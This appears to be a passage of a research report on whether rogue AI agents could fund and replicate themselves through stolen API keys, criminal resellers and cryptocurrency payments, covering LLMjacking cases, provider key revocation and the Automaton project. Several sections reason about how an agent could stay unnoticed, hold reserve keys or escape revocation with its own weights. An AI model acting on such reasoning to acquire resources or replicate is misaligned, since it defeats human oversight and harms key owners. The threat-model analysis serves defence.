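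A GitGuardian researcher found the leak and contacted Krebs because the project's owner had not responded. GitGuardian had an interest in publicising such leaks, but Philippe Caturegli, who runs a separate security consultancy, confirmed that the credentials worked and gave high-level access to three accounts on AWS GovCloud, the part of Amazon's cloud computing service reserved for government work. KrebsOnSecurity did not report whether the accounts had spending limits or could start expensive processors. CISA said it had no indication that anyone had compromised sensitive data.

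The project went offline soon after Krebs and Caturegli's firm alerted CISA, but the AWS keys continued to work for another 48 hours, so anyone who had already copied them could still have used them. On 22 May, a week after the GitGuardian researcher contacted Krebs, KrebsOnSecurity reported that CISA was still trying to invalidate the leaked credentials.

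## What the criminal trade in stolen AI access shows

People have been stealing and reselling access to language models since at least 2024. The charges they have run up give some idea of how much inference a working key can pay for, which counts of leaked keys don't measure. These thefts are the closest available evidence of what an AI agent could get from stolen credentials, although a criminal gang and an agent differ in ways that affect the comparison.

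### From a first case to a resale business

The security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) described attackers who had stolen cloud credentials and were trying to use them to reach Anthropic's Claude models. Their software could check credentials for ten AI services. They did only enough to learn what each credential allowed, without asking the models any real questions. Brucato thought they meant to sell the access, because they appeared to be using a proxy, a program that passes customers' requests to a pool of stolen accounts without revealing the credentials.

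Brucato estimated that such an attack could cost a victim over $46,000 a day. This was a worst-case calculation and not a bill that anyone had received. It assumed an average price of $0.016 per thousand tokens and a thief who used the full limit of 500,000 tokens a minute in four regions, all day:

500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080

Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised the estimate to more than $100,000 a day because newer models cost more. Sysdig had recorded more than 85,000 requests by attackers, including 61,000 within three hours on one day in July. About 95% of the prompts it analysed were for role-play, much of it sexual. One user seemed to be a student at a Russian university who wanted help with a degree project. Amazon and Microsoft had restricted their services in Russia, and Sysdig found that some attackers sold access to people who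 lived in sanctioned countries or had been banned by an AI provider. An AI agent with no legal identity would be a similar customer, since it too would have trouble opening its own account.

By early 2026 the trade was better organised. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, reported that decoy servers run by their company, Pillar Security, had recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December and January, or 972 a day. They described an operation in which one part searched for exposed AI systems, another tested them, and a third, a marketplace, resold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40–60% below the normal price.

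In the 35,000 sessions, attackers were trying to get into systems that seemed to have no login, so the figure doesn't measure stolen keys or sales. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign apparently aimed more at companies' internal networks. The sessions do show that anyone who leaves an AI system open can expect attackers to find it quickly. Pillar sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from the publicity.

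*Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes research by the security company Bitsight, which followed 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026. One reseller on these forums advertised an open-weight model at $0.053 per million input tokens, 95% below the developer's price of $1.12, though an advertisement doesn't prove that customers get the model they paid for. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) describes another service, which charges about $60 a month for unlimited use and which Google believes runs on stolen keys.

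Techzine reported in September that the average market price of an AI account had doubled during 2026. The price could have risen because there were more buyers, because providers were closing accounts faster and reducing the supply, or because each account came with a larger allowance.

The best evidence on the size of the thefts is from November 2026. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on the work of Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that investigates break-ins for companies. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases, and that the victims included banks, retailers, and technology and transport companies on both sides of the Pacific. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the highest total, up to $1 million. These are the worst cases among victims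 who hired a specialist, so they are weak evidence about an ordinary theft. But they show that some victims have since been billed the six-figure daily costs that Sysdig could only calculate in 2024.

### Microsoft's lawsuit

Most of these figures come from companies that sell security. A court filing is a better source in one respect, because lawyers need grounds for the facts they allege and the defendants can dispute them. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia over the theft of access to its Azure OpenAI Service, which runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers.

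Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) identified four of the defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft said it had discovered in late July 2024 that somebody was using customers' API keys to make prohibited images. It alleged systematic theft from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, but did not know how the defendants had obtained all the keys. The defendants allegedly built software that let people use stolen keys without writing code, and used it with others to make thousands of harmful images.

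Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators, who built the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels; and users. A year later, Cohen and Fogel found a different division of labour in another operation, but in both, a customer could run a model on stolen access without knowing how to steal it.

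The complaint is much less informative about scale. American computer fraud law required Microsoft to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Microsoft said its costs and the value of the stolen service were both above that amount, but it gave no total. Someone emailed Microsoft's lawyers about a proxy with more than 3,500 users and possibly millions of dollars in stolen service. Some senders of such emails were suspected members of the network trying to blame one another, so these numbers deserve little weight.

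The court's preliminary injunction allowed Microsoft to seize a website the network depended on. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* credits the action with cutting off the group's revenue, although that is the plaintiff's assessment. Anyone who got model access only through that site would have lost it at once, even if the stolen keys behind it still worked.

### The theft from METR

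The fullest public account of a single theft comes from a victim with no security product to sell. In March 2026 a METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server that held one of the nonprofit's API keys. An application on the server, written largely by AI, was supposed to require a login. A flaw silently turned this requirement off, which left the server open to the internet for several days. Attackers took the key and gave themselves a way back into the server. Over the next three weeks they used about $600,000 worth of credits:

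$600,000 ÷ 21 days = about $28,600 a day, or $1,190 an hour

METR has not published daily figures, so the thieves may have used far more on some days than on others. The $600,000 total is the commercial value of credits that METR had received for free, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*, so it is neither METR's loss nor the thieves' profit. If the thieves had resold all the credits at the discounts Cohen and Fogel found, they would have earned between $240,000 and $360,000, but METR does not say whether they resold any.

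An API-dependent agent would need the inference itself, whatever its resale value. If each copy of an agent needed $50 of inference a day, this one key could have kept about 570 copies running for three weeks, as long as they had another source of money for servers. All 570 would have stopped when METR replaced the key.

Few keys would last so long under such heavy use, because most organisations would have had at least one warning that METR lacked. METR received no bill and could not set a spending limit on the key. Heavy use looked normal because METR runs large evaluations of models before their release. Its internal dashboard also did not show everyone the requests rejected for exceeding usage limits.

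Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes a theft from a much smaller victim than METR, a team of three developers in Mexico who normally spent $180 a month on Google's AI services. In February 2026 someone used their key to run up about $82,000 in two days. The account is based on a post by one of the developers, who said Google had not agreed to reduce the bill. If the figures are right, these thieves spent about $41,000 a day, more than the thieves who robbed METR. METR lost seven times as much in total because the theft lasted three weeks.

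METR has since started monitoring keys for unusual use, added spending alerts where it can, and shortened the life of its credentials. If the key had stopped working after two days, the thieves would have used about $57,000 of credits at the same average rate.

### An agent in the same market

These cases show that stolen access can run models on a far larger scale than a small group of agents would need, and that the thief can use it without passing an identity check. On this point, they support the view that resources are within an agent's reach.

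An agent might also attract less attention than a gang. Thieves who resell access have a reason to use a key as heavily as they can before someone revokes it, but an agent that only needed to keep running could use much less. Whether the victim would notice depends largely on how much they usually spend. The team in Mexico spent about $6 a day, so an extra $50 a day would have multiplied its bill by nine. An organisation that spends tens of thousands of dollars a day probably wouldn't notice $50. An agent trying to hide would therefore do best with keys from heavy users, who are a small minority of the people who leak them. Nobody knows how long thefts this small usually last, because the published cases are the ones that victims noticed.

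The agent would have to compete for those keys. Cohen and Fogel found that the marketplace's operators tested exposed systems an average of two to eight hours after public scans found them, so a slower agent would often arrive second. Sharing a key with a gang could be worse than missing it, because the gang's heavy use would soon alert the owner. Sysdig saw attackers use the same credentials from many internet addresses. Some of these competitors also use AI. In May 2026, METR faced a second campaign by attackers who seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to the most advanced models. They relied heavily on agents to search for weaknesses in METR's systems, but METR found no sign that they reached any non-public data.

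Instead of stealing a key, an agent could buy stolen access from a reseller. Morin (2026) argues in *LLMjacking*, a later Sysdig article, that because of this trade, attackers no longer need any technical skill. A reseller with a pool of accounts can also replace those that fail, so the agent would not have to keep searching for new keys. At a discount of 40–60%, the $5 of inference in the earlier example would cost $2 to $3, so the agent could charge less than a customer would pay the model's developer and still make a profit. It would first have to earn the money and get it to the reseller, though some resellers take cryptocurrency.

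Buying from criminals would make the agent dependent on them. A reseller could take its money and deliver nothing, or substitute a cheaper model, and the agent would have little legal recourse. A proxy also carries every instruction and reply. Since an agent acts on the model's replies, a dishonest reseller could control the agent by changing them. Microsoft's seizure also showed that one court order can cut off all the customers of a shared source of access.

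An agent with its own weights would not need a model provider or a reseller, and people have already run a model on stolen compute. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* reports that a suspected Chinese espionage group installed an open-weight model inside cloud systems it had broken into. The model ran at the victims' expense, and its requests never reached an outside company that might have noticed them. This is close to the weight replication that safety researchers worry about, except that people chose the target and installed the model. The group had kept its access to some research networks for more than a year, which suggests more skill and patience than most criminals have. Bitsight found growing interest in open-weight models among skilled forum members.

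### What gangs have that an agent lacks

The most important difference between thieves and an API-dependent agent is that the agent can't plan anything once it loses its only source of inference, so it needs a second source before the first one fails. Thieves lose income when a key stops working, but they can start planning the next theft the same day.

A reserve of stolen keys would help an agent a great deal if the agent could maintain it. Suppose each key has a 10% chance of failing each day. An agent with one key would last ten days on average. If it held three keys and replaced each failed one by the next day, all three would fail on the same day only about once in a thousand days (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). It would need about two new keys a week. The thousand-day figure applies only if the keys fail independently, and it would be far too optimistic if they all came from one provider that revoked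 them together.

Gangs also divide the work among people. Members of the network Microsoft sued lived in several countries and had different roles, and the sellers Bitsight watched had access to restricted forums, where a newcomer may have to earn trust. A lone agent would have to do every job itself, or pay or persuade someone to help. But relying on people also makes a gang vulnerable. After Microsoft's filing became public, members of the network began accusing one another and speculating about the unnamed defendants' identities. An agent can't be sued or arrested, though any people who help it can be.

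The sums stolen also measure only the amount of inference, not its reliability. Most of the use Sysdig observed was role-play, and a person whose story breaks off can come back later. An agent setting up a copy of itself on a new server may need hundreds of replies in a row from a model good enough for the task, so a pool of stolen accounts that is adequate for role-play could easily be inadequate for the agent.

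The product in this market that most resembles a self-supporting agent still depends on a person. Bitsight found a seller offering an automated hacking tool that runs on stolen keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. The seller claimed the tool had found 1,072 weaknesses on 199 machines, a figure Bitsight could not verify. An agent does the scanning at the key owner's expense, but the buyer has to supply the keys, set the budget and choose the targets.

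## How well providers detect and revoke leaked keys

Some leaked keys stop working within seconds because an automatic scan finds them and the issuer disables them. Others last for years. 64% of the working secrets GitGuardian found in 2022 still worked in January 2026. How long a key lasts depends mainly on whether the issuer learns of the leak and whether it then disables the key or waits for the owner to do so.

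### From a blocked upload to a disabled key

The earliest defence is to stop secrets from being published. GitHub's *What is push protection?* describes a scan that checks new code when a developer uploads ("pushes") it and blocks the upload if it contains a recognisable secret. According to GitGuardian, GitHub began turning this on by default for all public projects in March 2024. Developers can override the block, for instance if they think it is a false alarm. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* lists 532 patterns that GitHub can recognise, but the block applies only to recent key formats that GitHub can identify with confidence, to avoid repeatedly interrupting legitimate work. People still published 28.65 million secrets in 2025, though that total doesn't show how many the block prevented.

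GitHub also scans published code for keys that get through. Many companies that issue keys have joined a partnership programme, and GitHub's *Secret scanning for partners* explains that when the scan finds one of their keys, GitHub alerts the company directly. The company then checks the key and decides whether to revoke it, issue a new one or contact the owner, all without the owner having to do anything.

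OpenAI joined the programme in June 2021. GitHub (2021) announced that OpenAI would disable reported keys automatically and that the whole process would take a few seconds. Anthropic joined in August 2024, and GitHub (2024) described the same arrangement, in which Anthropic revokes the key and then tells the user. According to Google's *Troubleshooting guide*, the company blocks known leaked keys from accessing its Gemini models but is still working on warning owners promptly.

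When AWS finds a customer's key in public, it leaves the key active but attaches a quarantine policy that blocks certain actions. The key can no longer start servers or run models on Bedrock, AWS's service for renting access to language models. It also can't create new users or keys, which a thief could otherwise use to stay in the account after the owner deleted the leaked key. AWS then emails the owner and opens a support case, but the owner has to delete the key.

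The quarantine would stop an AI agent from starting new servers or running inference, the two things it most needs from a cloud account. But it does not affect existing resources, so a server that the agent had already started would keep running. The counts of working keys probably include some quarantined AWS keys, because a harmless validity check usually tests only whether a key can identify its owner to AWS, and a quarantined key still can.

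### Protections that customers have to switch on

A provider that doesn't know about a leak can still limit the damage by capping what each customer spends. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes two controls. An alert sends a message when spending reaches a chosen amount but lets requests continue, while a hard limit makes further requests fail. OpenAI added hard limits for organisations and projects on 22 July 2026, according to its *Changelog*. Before then, a user in the forum thread *Project limits not being respected* set a $1 budget on a test project and found that requests still went through after the money ran out. OpenAI also assigns every organisation a monthly usage limit, but a customer who wants a lower hard limit has to turn it on.

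Google applies a monthly cap to most accounts automatically. In Google's *Billing*, the cap starts at $250 for a new paying customer and rises to $2,000 once the customer has paid $100 and three days have passed since the first payment. A customer who has paid $1,000 over at least 30 days gets a cap of between $20,000 and $100,000 or more. This may protect small customers less than it seems to. The Mexican team that normally spent $180 a month, and whose stolen key ran up about $82,000 in two days, would have qualified for the highest tier after six months of ordinary use:

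$180 × 6 = $1,080

Under these rules, the automatic cap might have stopped that theft at $20,000, or it might not have stopped it at all. The team could have set a lower cap for its own project. Such caps take effect after a delay of about ten minutes, and the customer pays for anything spent during the delay, according to Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*. At the thieves' average rate of $41,000 a day, ten minutes would have cost about $285.

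Prepayment is a stronger control for small accounts. Google puts new Gemini customers on a prepaid plan with a minimum purchase of $10, and their keys stop working when the balance reaches zero. Customers can choose automatic top-ups, but these weaken the protection unless the customer also limits the monthly total. If most new developers prepay small amounts, many of the keys they leak will be worth very little to an agent.

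Customers generally also have to set up alerts about unusual activity themselves. AWS sells an opt-in monitoring service that looks for abnormal use of exposed credentials, and Google advises its customers to set up billing alerts. METR had no billing alerts on its stolen key and took three weeks to notice the theft. An alert also helps only if somebody reads it and recognises the traffic as theft.

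The most thorough protection is a credential that expires before a thief can make much use of it. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* recommends giving every key an expiry date, and administrators can enforce a maximum lifetime for new keys. Better still, a program can avoid storing a permanent key by proving its identity to a service that OpenAI trusts in exchange for a short-lived token. AWS has a similar system. A token that lasts an hour is useless by the next day if it leaks into public code. A customer can also restrict a key to particular internet addresses, so that it doesn't work from anywhere else.

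These measures are much weaker against an agent running on the customer's own server, because the server can obtain new tokens and has an approved address. They also depend on customers changing how their software works. In the 2026 SE Radio episode *Dwayne McDaniel on the Engineering Challenges of Secrets Management*, McDaniel, who works for GitGuardian, said that API keys still don't expire by default and that the move to credentials with expiry dates is lagging.

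### Thieves against scanners

Researchers can measure how quickly thieves act by leaking decoy keys and recording every attempt to use them. In the most precisely timed test, by the consultancy Xebia, an employee published an AWS key on GitHub. AWS attached the quarantine policy 67 seconds later, 13 seconds before somebody first tried the key. AWS's warning email arrived 36 seconds after that first attempt.

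That was a single test of a version of the quarantine that AWS replaced in August 2024, so the test is probably more than two years old. According to Sysdig, AWS had added more actions to the quarantine by October 2024. The decoy key could do almost nothing even before AWS restricted it, so the test measured speed, not whether the quarantine would have prevented a serious theft.

Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes a larger experiment in early 2025, in which the security company Entro posted working AWS keys on several kinds of public site. Defenders had slightly more time in this experiment, with the first attempt to use a key coming 17 minutes after the leak on average and nine minutes after it in the fastest case. Attackers looked up the account's spending and which language models it could reach before they tried to run any. Entro recorded hundreds of attempts to run models, all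 of which failed because it had limited the keys' permissions in advance. Cabra, who is Entro's director of product marketing, doesn't report how quickly AWS restricted the keys, so the experiment doesn't show whether AWS acted before attackers first tried them.

By September 2026, some thieves were trying to use keys almost as soon as they stole them. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) recorded six rented machines taking 53 decoy AWS credentials from a group of decoy servers over six days. Within ten seconds of each theft, the thieves tried to use the credential to run the cheapest model on Bedrock. The ten seconds ran from the theft, not from when the credential became public, so they aren't comparable with Xebia's 80 seconds or Entro's 17 minutes. But a scan that takes a minute would be too late to prevent the first use of a key stolen this way, and a scan of public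 code would never find a key taken directly from a server.

Revoking a leaked key after an agent has started using it may be too late to spare the victim any charges, but it still limits how long the agent can run on that key. Inference can't be saved up like stolen money, so a key that works for an hour provides only an hour of inference, however early the agent got it. A stolen cloud credential is more dangerous in this respect, because a few seconds may be enough to start a server that keeps running after the credential stops working.

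All three tests used AWS credentials, so they don't show how fast OpenAI, Anthropic or Google disables a leaked model key. *Threat hunters find Google API keys still usable 23 minutes after deletion* (Johnson, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Aikido could still use some Google keys for up to 23 minutes after the owner had deleted them. At $41,000 a day, 23 minutes of theft would cost the owner about $650, a minor loss, and the delay would barely extend the time an agent could run.

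### Leaks that never reach the issuer

For each company, automatic revocation depends on GitHub recognising its keys and on the company having joined the programme. In July 2026, *Improvements to secret scanning and public monitoring* (2026) announced that GitHub could now recognise keys from two more companies, Resend and APIclub. Resend had also become a partner, so GitHub sends it exposed Resend keys. GitHub's list of patterns doesn't show APIclub as a partner, and GitHub only warns the project's owner about an exposed APIclub key.

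New AI companies are therefore likely to be poorly covered at first. GitGuardian (2026) reports that leaked keys for AI services are more likely than others to get past protections built for conventional software development. It gives no figure, and it sells a competing product, but the explanation is plausible because developers adopt a new AI service within weeks, before GitHub has added the service's key format to the upload block or the service has arranged to receive reports. The large developers whose models an agent would most want are better covered. For example, GitHub's list shows both the upload block and automatic reports for Anthropic's standard API keys. The gap matters more for smaller services that resell access to many models, because one of their keys may give access to several companies' models.

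GitGuardian also found that about 46% of critical secrets can't be checked with the vendor to see whether they work. A security team that acts only on confirmed keys would miss these, and automatic systems can't easily prioritize them. Someone may still be able to revoke them. Many are probably passwords and private keys that no outside company issued, which GitHub's scanner can't check either. These could do serious damage if misused, but most wouldn't give an agent access to inference, so the 46% figure is a poor measure of how well providers protect model access.

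Keys also leak outside public code. Demir and colleagues report that most of the keys they found on websites were in files that software generates when a developer prepares a site for release, so scanning the original source code would often miss them. Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys* describes a project by the security researcher Silas Cutler that searches the internet for keys and reports them to the companies that issued them. Google, OpenAI and the payment company Stripe worked with Cutler to accept reports automatically. Amazon and Microsoft relied on emails or a web portal, which is much slower when there are hundreds of reports to sort.

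By September 2025, Cutler's project had seen OpenAI keys 4,700 times, but there were only 103 different keys, each seen about 46 times on average. Disabling one key can therefore make dozens of exposed copies useless. Many agents searching independently would also keep finding the same few keys.

### Google's Gemini keys

Google itself caused public map keys to start giving access to its Gemini models, and it didn't warn the keys' owners. Leon gives the dates of Google's response.

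Truffle Security reported the problem on 21 November 2025, and four days later Google replied that the system was working as intended. The researchers then showed that some of Google's own public keys had the same flaw, including one that had been on a Google product's website since at least February 2023. On 2 December Google reclassified the report as a bug and asked for the full list of keys. By 12 December, three weeks after the first report, it had begun to block the exposed keys it knew about from accessing Gemini.

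Correcting the underlying design took much longer. According to Google, on 7 May 2026 Gemini began rejecting long-unused keys that were unrestricted, meaning their owners had not limited them to particular services. Presumably Google started with these because blocking them would disrupt few customers. On 19 June, almost seven months after the first report, Google began rejecting all unrestricted keys. It scheduled the end of the older type of key for September 2026. The replacement works only with Gemini by default, and Google says it can stop leaked replacement keys quickly.

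Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* relays two reports of large bills that customers received because of the delay, one for $10,000 from a Canadian business owner and one for $1 million from a developer. Neither report is independently confirmed, and it is unclear whether Google waived any of the charges. The reform should remove a whole class of accidental model keys. This is a larger gain than revoking the same number of keys one by one, because developers can no longer create new ones by turning on Gemini.

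### Why owners delay

Owners often have a good reason not to revoke a leaked key immediately, because every program that uses it will stop working. In its checklist for leaks, Google tells customers to create a new key, install it in their application and check that it works before they disable the old one. GitHub also suggests that developers consider replacing a secret before they revoke it. Replacing a key may take only a few minutes for a developer with one small application, but a company that has copied the same key into dozens of programs has to find them all first, and the thief can use the key in the meantime.

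The incentives also favour waiting to revoke a leaked key, because revocation can cause an immediate outage that customers will notice, while the owner may never see any harm from the leak, at least until a bill arrives. McDaniel describes hurried developers who put keeping a service running above everything else. When OpenAI disabled leaked keys without always telling the owners, users complained in the forum thread *API key disappeared from my account* that this could cause an outage at a very bad moment. An OpenAI employee defended the practice as a way to protect the account and OpenAI's services, and promised to work on better notices.

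Providers make different trade-offs between these risks. OpenAI and Anthropic accept that revocation may break a customer's application. AWS says it avoids disabling keys because that could disrupt the customer's business. The disruption might be much worse when a key controls a company's servers and not just its access to a language model. The quarantine is a reasonable compromise, since a typical application doesn't need to create new administrators to keep working, but it could still interrupt an application that runs models on Bedrock.

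Within two weeks of Demir and colleagues' warnings, about half of the exposed credentials had disappeared from the websites, but only roughly a quarter had stopped working. Some owners had apparently removed a key from the page without realizing that they also needed to revoke it. Anyone who had already copied the key could still use it.

### How a shorter lifetime limits copies

The number of credentials that an agent holds at any time equals the rate at which it gets new ones multiplied by how long each one lasts on average. Take an invented case in which a group of agents finds two working keys a day:

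2 keys a day × 10 days = 20 keys

2 keys a day × 1 day = 2 keys

Cutting the average lifetime of a leaked key from ten days to one reduces the stock of working keys by 90%, even if agents find new keys at the same rate. The formula gives a long-run average and assumes that the rate and the average lifetime are constant.

An average of ten days can come from a mixture of very different keys. If providers revoke 90% of keys after an hour and miss the other 10%, which last 100 days, the average lifetime is:

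(0.9 × 1/24) + (0.1 × 100) = about 10 days

Revoking the first group after 30 minutes would hardly change the average, but reducing the share that providers miss from 10% to 5% would cut it to about five days. These numbers are also invented, but they resemble reality, where automatic revocation is fast and its coverage is incomplete. Persuading more companies to accept automatic reports would probably do more to limit a population of agents than making the existing system faster.

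By the same reasoning, a population of copies grows if each copy starts more than one other, on average, before its key fails. Suppose each copy depends on one key, stops when that key fails, and finds a new key every five days on average, which it uses to start another copy. If keys last ten days, each copy starts two others on average before providers cut it off, so the population grows. If keys last one day, each copy starts 0.2 on average, so a population of 100 would leave about 20 successors, then about four, then probably one or none. The break-even lifetime is five days, when each copy starts one other on average. If keys last less than that, the population shrinks and eventually dies out, although a lucky copy may last a long time.

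Even above the threshold, a line of copies can die out by chance. If keys last ten days on average and are equally likely to fail on any day, a line that begins with one copy has a 50% chance of dying out. If ten copies start separate lines, the chance that all ten die out is about 0.1% (0.5 to the power of 10).

That last figure assumes that the copies lose their keys independently, which is as doubtful here as for a reserve of keys from one provider. Copies of the same agent would tend to search the same way, so adding one key format to GitHub's scan could cut them all off on the same day. The supply of keys would also shrink as the population grew, because the copies would increasingly find keys that other copies or criminal gangs were already using. Both effects make the example too favourable to the agents, although it also leaves out ways a copy could survive losing a key, such as holding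 several in reserve or switching to an open-weight model.

There are no good estimates of the real values. GitGuardian's retests measure how long keys last after a leak, but not how long they last under heavy use. Nobody has published the rate at which an agent could find keys that give useful amounts of inference. Researchers would need to measure both numbers before they could use the example to predict whether a population would grow.

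### Beyond the reach of revocation

Revoking a leaked credential stops a copy of an agent only while the copy still needs that credential. Once the copy has its model's weights on other hardware, revocation can't stop it, and someone has to find the machine and switch it off.

Revoking a stolen model key also doesn't shut down a server that an agent has paid for by other means. A copy on that server that relied on the key to reach its model would stop working, but its files would stay there until the hosting company closed the account. If other copies survived, one might be able to give it a new key.

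An agent that paid for its own model access would avoid leak detection, because its key would never have appeared in public. To stop it, the provider would have to refuse to open an account without proof of identity, or recognise from the agent's behaviour that the customer was a self-replicating program and close the account.

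## Whether cryptocurrency removes the identity check on buying compute

Cryptocurrency lets a program hold and send money without showing anyone identification, but it doesn't oblige anyone to sell that program a server. Arguments about agents and payments often conflate three questions: whether software can hold money without an identity, whether it can earn any, and whether someone will sell it compute. A self-custodial wallet settles only the first. The wallet starts out empty, but a program can create it in a fraction of a second by generating a private key, which is the sound part of Qureshi's case for crypto.

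Cryptocurrency removes the identity check on buying compute only when the seller chooses not to do its own. A server company that accepts only cards gets a rough identity check from the bank that issued the card, which has usually verified the holder. A company that accepts cryptocurrency has no bank to rely on and must decide whether to check customers itself. It also has less commercial reason to do so, since nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency payment by reporting a stolen card.

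### Paying by the request

Several companies have published standards that let software pay for things. The most widely used is x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched in May 2025. It is named after the web status code 402 "Payment Required", which engineers reserved in 1997. The code went largely unused because card fees made very small payments uneconomic. When a program requests something from a website, such as a page of data or a model's reply, the site's server returns the code with a price. The program then repeats its request with a signed authorisation to pay. A company called a facilitator checks the authorisation and records the payment on a blockchain, a cryptocurrency network's public ledger.

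Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* presents x402 as an agreed format for requesting payment from bots. Websites on Cloudflare's network send bots more than a billion HTTP 402 ("Payment Required") codes a day, but many bots can't act on them without such a format. Stellar, a foundation that supports another cryptocurrency network, describes the appeal to agents as "No accounts, no subscriptions, no API keys."

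Charging for each request would reduce the number of leaked keys, because the site wouldn't need to issue any. But every buyer would instead hold a wallet's private key, which nobody can revoke. Anyone who stole it could take the wallet's whole balance at once, but no more than that.

In July 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that looks after shared software projects, launched a 40-member body to run the x402 standard. Members include AWS, Google, Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Stripe and Circle, the company behind the stablecoin USDC. Their support makes x402 more likely to become common, but joining doesn't commit them to renting servers to wallet holders they haven't identified. The standard also supports card payments, so a purchase through x402 isn't necessarily anonymous.

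Payment without an account works best for small purchases, such as a single search or a single reply from a model. Someone who rents out a server has more reason to want the customer's name, because the customer can use the server to send spam or attack other people.

### How much of the trade is real

The sums paid through x402 are small, and most of them don't come from agents. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) traced about $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments through known x402 facilitators between May 2025 and September 2026, or about 26 cents per payment. About half, $25.62 million, remained after he removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two buyers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers. Hodge works for TRM Labs, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency.

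It is harder to tell which of the remaining payments agents made, because an ordinary script that runs on a timer leaves exactly the same record. Hodge used two tests. The lenient one counted any wallet whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The strict one also required the pattern to last for months, and the wallet either to appear in a public registry of agents or to have paid more than one seller. The tests attributed between 0.6% and 7.5% of the screened trade to agents:

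$25.62 million × 0.006 = about $154,000

$25.62 million × 0.075 = about $1.9 million

That averages roughly $10,000 to $120,000 a month over sixteen months. Hodge also reports that agents move only $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which fits the strict test. He acknowledges that he may have missed some agents, because an agent that always buys the same service at the same price looks like a script.

In a study commissioned by Visa, the data company Artemis counted $15.0 million in x402 payments up to 21 April 2026, after excluding tests and wash trading, in which people pay themselves to make a service look busy. That is about $1.3 million a month, close to the $1.6 million a month in Hodge's screened total. Four Pillars, a cryptocurrency research firm, reports that Artemis classed an average of 64% of x402 transactions as artificial between November 2025 and February 2026, with a one-day peak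 of 90%.

Headline figures can therefore greatly overstate real trade. Vaughn (2026), in *Half of x402's Transaction Volume Is Artificial*, contrasts a reported $24 million in 30 days with real trade of about $28,000 a day, or about $840,000 over the same period. The $24 million is also hard to reconcile with Hodge's count, since it would be nearly half of everything he found in sixteen months.

### Automaton

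On 17 February 2026 a developer, Sigil Wen, announced Automaton, an open-source project meant to show that an agent could support itself with such payments. Its agents are designed to earn their own running costs and replicate. According to the documentation, published by Wen's Conway Research, an agent that cannot pay stops existing.

Wen argues that needing human permission to make payments has held back AI autonomy, according to TBPN Digest's (2026) summary of an interview. An agent with a wallet and stablecoins could pay for servers, web addresses and its own inference without a person approving each step. It could also edit its own code and move to better models as they appeared. Wen took the idea from Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical game in which a few simple rules produce complicated patterns.

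According to an article about the project republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, an agent that became profitable enough was supposed to start a "child" with its own wallet and some initial money. A child that earned nothing would die. Profit therefore limits how fast the population can grow. For example, if a child needs $60 to start and its parent makes $2 a day after costs, the parent can afford one child a month. An agent that loses a few cents a day has no children and eventually stops.

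According to CryptoRank, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin publicly warned against separating AI from human feedback and argued for AI that gives people more power instead. He objects to the goal, so his objection would hold even if all these agents went bankrupt. Qu and colleagues' concern about agents drifting into crime is similar, because an agent that must pay its own costs gets its feedback mainly from its income rather than from people. COAI Research's *Position* treats Automaton as an example of gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose control to AI systems little by little.

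The project was less independent than its slogan suggests. Wen wrote in an update to the documentation that he had bought more physical servers to give the agents "more homes". An agent on one of those servers may not have needed a human to approve its payments, but it needed Wen to keep the machines running. If he had stopped, or a court had ordered him to, all the agents there would have gone down, however much money they had.

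### What agents have earned

Promoters' claims about Automaton's success are weak evidence that its agents earned income. MEXC's article reports that more than 18,000 agents were registered within days, and that a token launched by the project's followers briefly exceeded $11 million in market value before its price fell sharply. The article is promotional and deserves little weight. Registering an agent doesn't show that it found a customer, and the token's market value is the price of one coin multiplied by the number of coins, not money that any agent received. According to the article, the token was supposed to pass part of its trading fees to Wen, but those fees would have come from people speculating on the project and gone to Wen rather than to an agent.

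Hodge's figures provide a rough check. If 18,000 agents had made all the x402 payments that passed even his lenient test, each would have spent less than $7 a month:

$120,000 ÷ 18,000 = $6.67

Under the strict test it would be about 50 cents. Automaton agents may have paid in ways that Hodge didn't count, and monthly totals varied. Still, it seems unlikely that most of the registered agents ran for long and covered their own costs through x402. MEXC's article, CryptoRank and TBPN Digest give no count of agents that covered their costs, and no example of a child agent that kept running on its own earnings after its parent stopped.

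Outside Automaton, the best data are on what agents spend. In Hodge's analysis, agents spent $5,000 to $11,000 a month, and much of that presumably came from budgets their owners gave them. Agents could also earn or spend money through cards or direct transfers that x402 records don't show, so their total income could be higher or lower than this figure. But it is the only measurement with a published method, and it is tiny. The thieves who used METR's key went through $11,000 of inference in a little over nine hours on average. At $50 a day per copy, $11,000 would keep about seven copies of an agent running for a month.

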